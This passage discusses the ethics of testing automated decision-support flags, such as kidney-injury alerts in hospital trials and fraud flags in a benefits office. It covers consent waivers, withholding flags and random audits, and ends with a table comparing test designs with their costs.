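Hiding useful flags at random could harm the people whose cases reviewers judge without them. The six-hospital trial of kidney alerts enrolled its 6,030 patients without their consent. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* explains that the alert was "deemed unlikely to affect patient welfare" and that telling patients their diagnosis would have changed the care of those without alerts. The higher death rate with alerts at two of the hospitals may have been due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt assumptions like the first one. It also shows that withholding an untested flag is not always riskier than showing it, because nobody yet knows whether the flag helps.

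*Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support in patient records, most of them trials of alerts. Fifty of the trials waived consent. Only 46 had a main outcome that included a clinical measure, about 15% of the alert trials measured alert fatigue, and three trials reported ongoing checks of the system's performance. Researchers who test a flag on people without their consent have a strong duty to measure what happens to those people and to stop early if the results are bad.

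The ethical harm of a test depends on what it withholds. If an office hides a flag but still reviews the case, the person gets the same review they would have had without the system. If it leaves a high-risk case unreviewed, a child may stay in danger or a fraudster may get paid. And if it picks cases at random, honest people face checks that nothing in their claims would have prompted. In the two-by-two example, each stream of randomly chosen cases puts about 569 honest people through a review. A benefits office could spare most of them a delay by paying first and checking afterwards, though it would have to recover any money it paid to fraudsters.

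An office can run the test without withholding flags by recording each reviewer's decision before and after showing the flag. However, Kunar found in experiments that searching before seeing the flag can change how reviewers use it.

| Test | What it can detect | Main cost or ethical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running at a fixed number of alerts | A detector that fails on live cases, or a badly set threshold | Nobody benefits from correct flags during the test |
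| Random audit of unflagged cases | Problems that the system misses | Many hours of work, and checks on people who gave no cause for suspicion |
| Random display of flags | Changes in the reviewer's judgement | Some reviewers work without flags that might have helped |
| Random choice of cases for review | The effect of selection | Some high-risk cases go unreviewed, and more honest people face checks |
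| Seeded cases | Known problems that reviewers overlook | Reviewers spend time on fake cases and may change how they judge real ones |
| Trial with independently recorded outcomes | Benefit or harm from the whole system | Large numbers of people, years of follow-up, and possible harm in either group |
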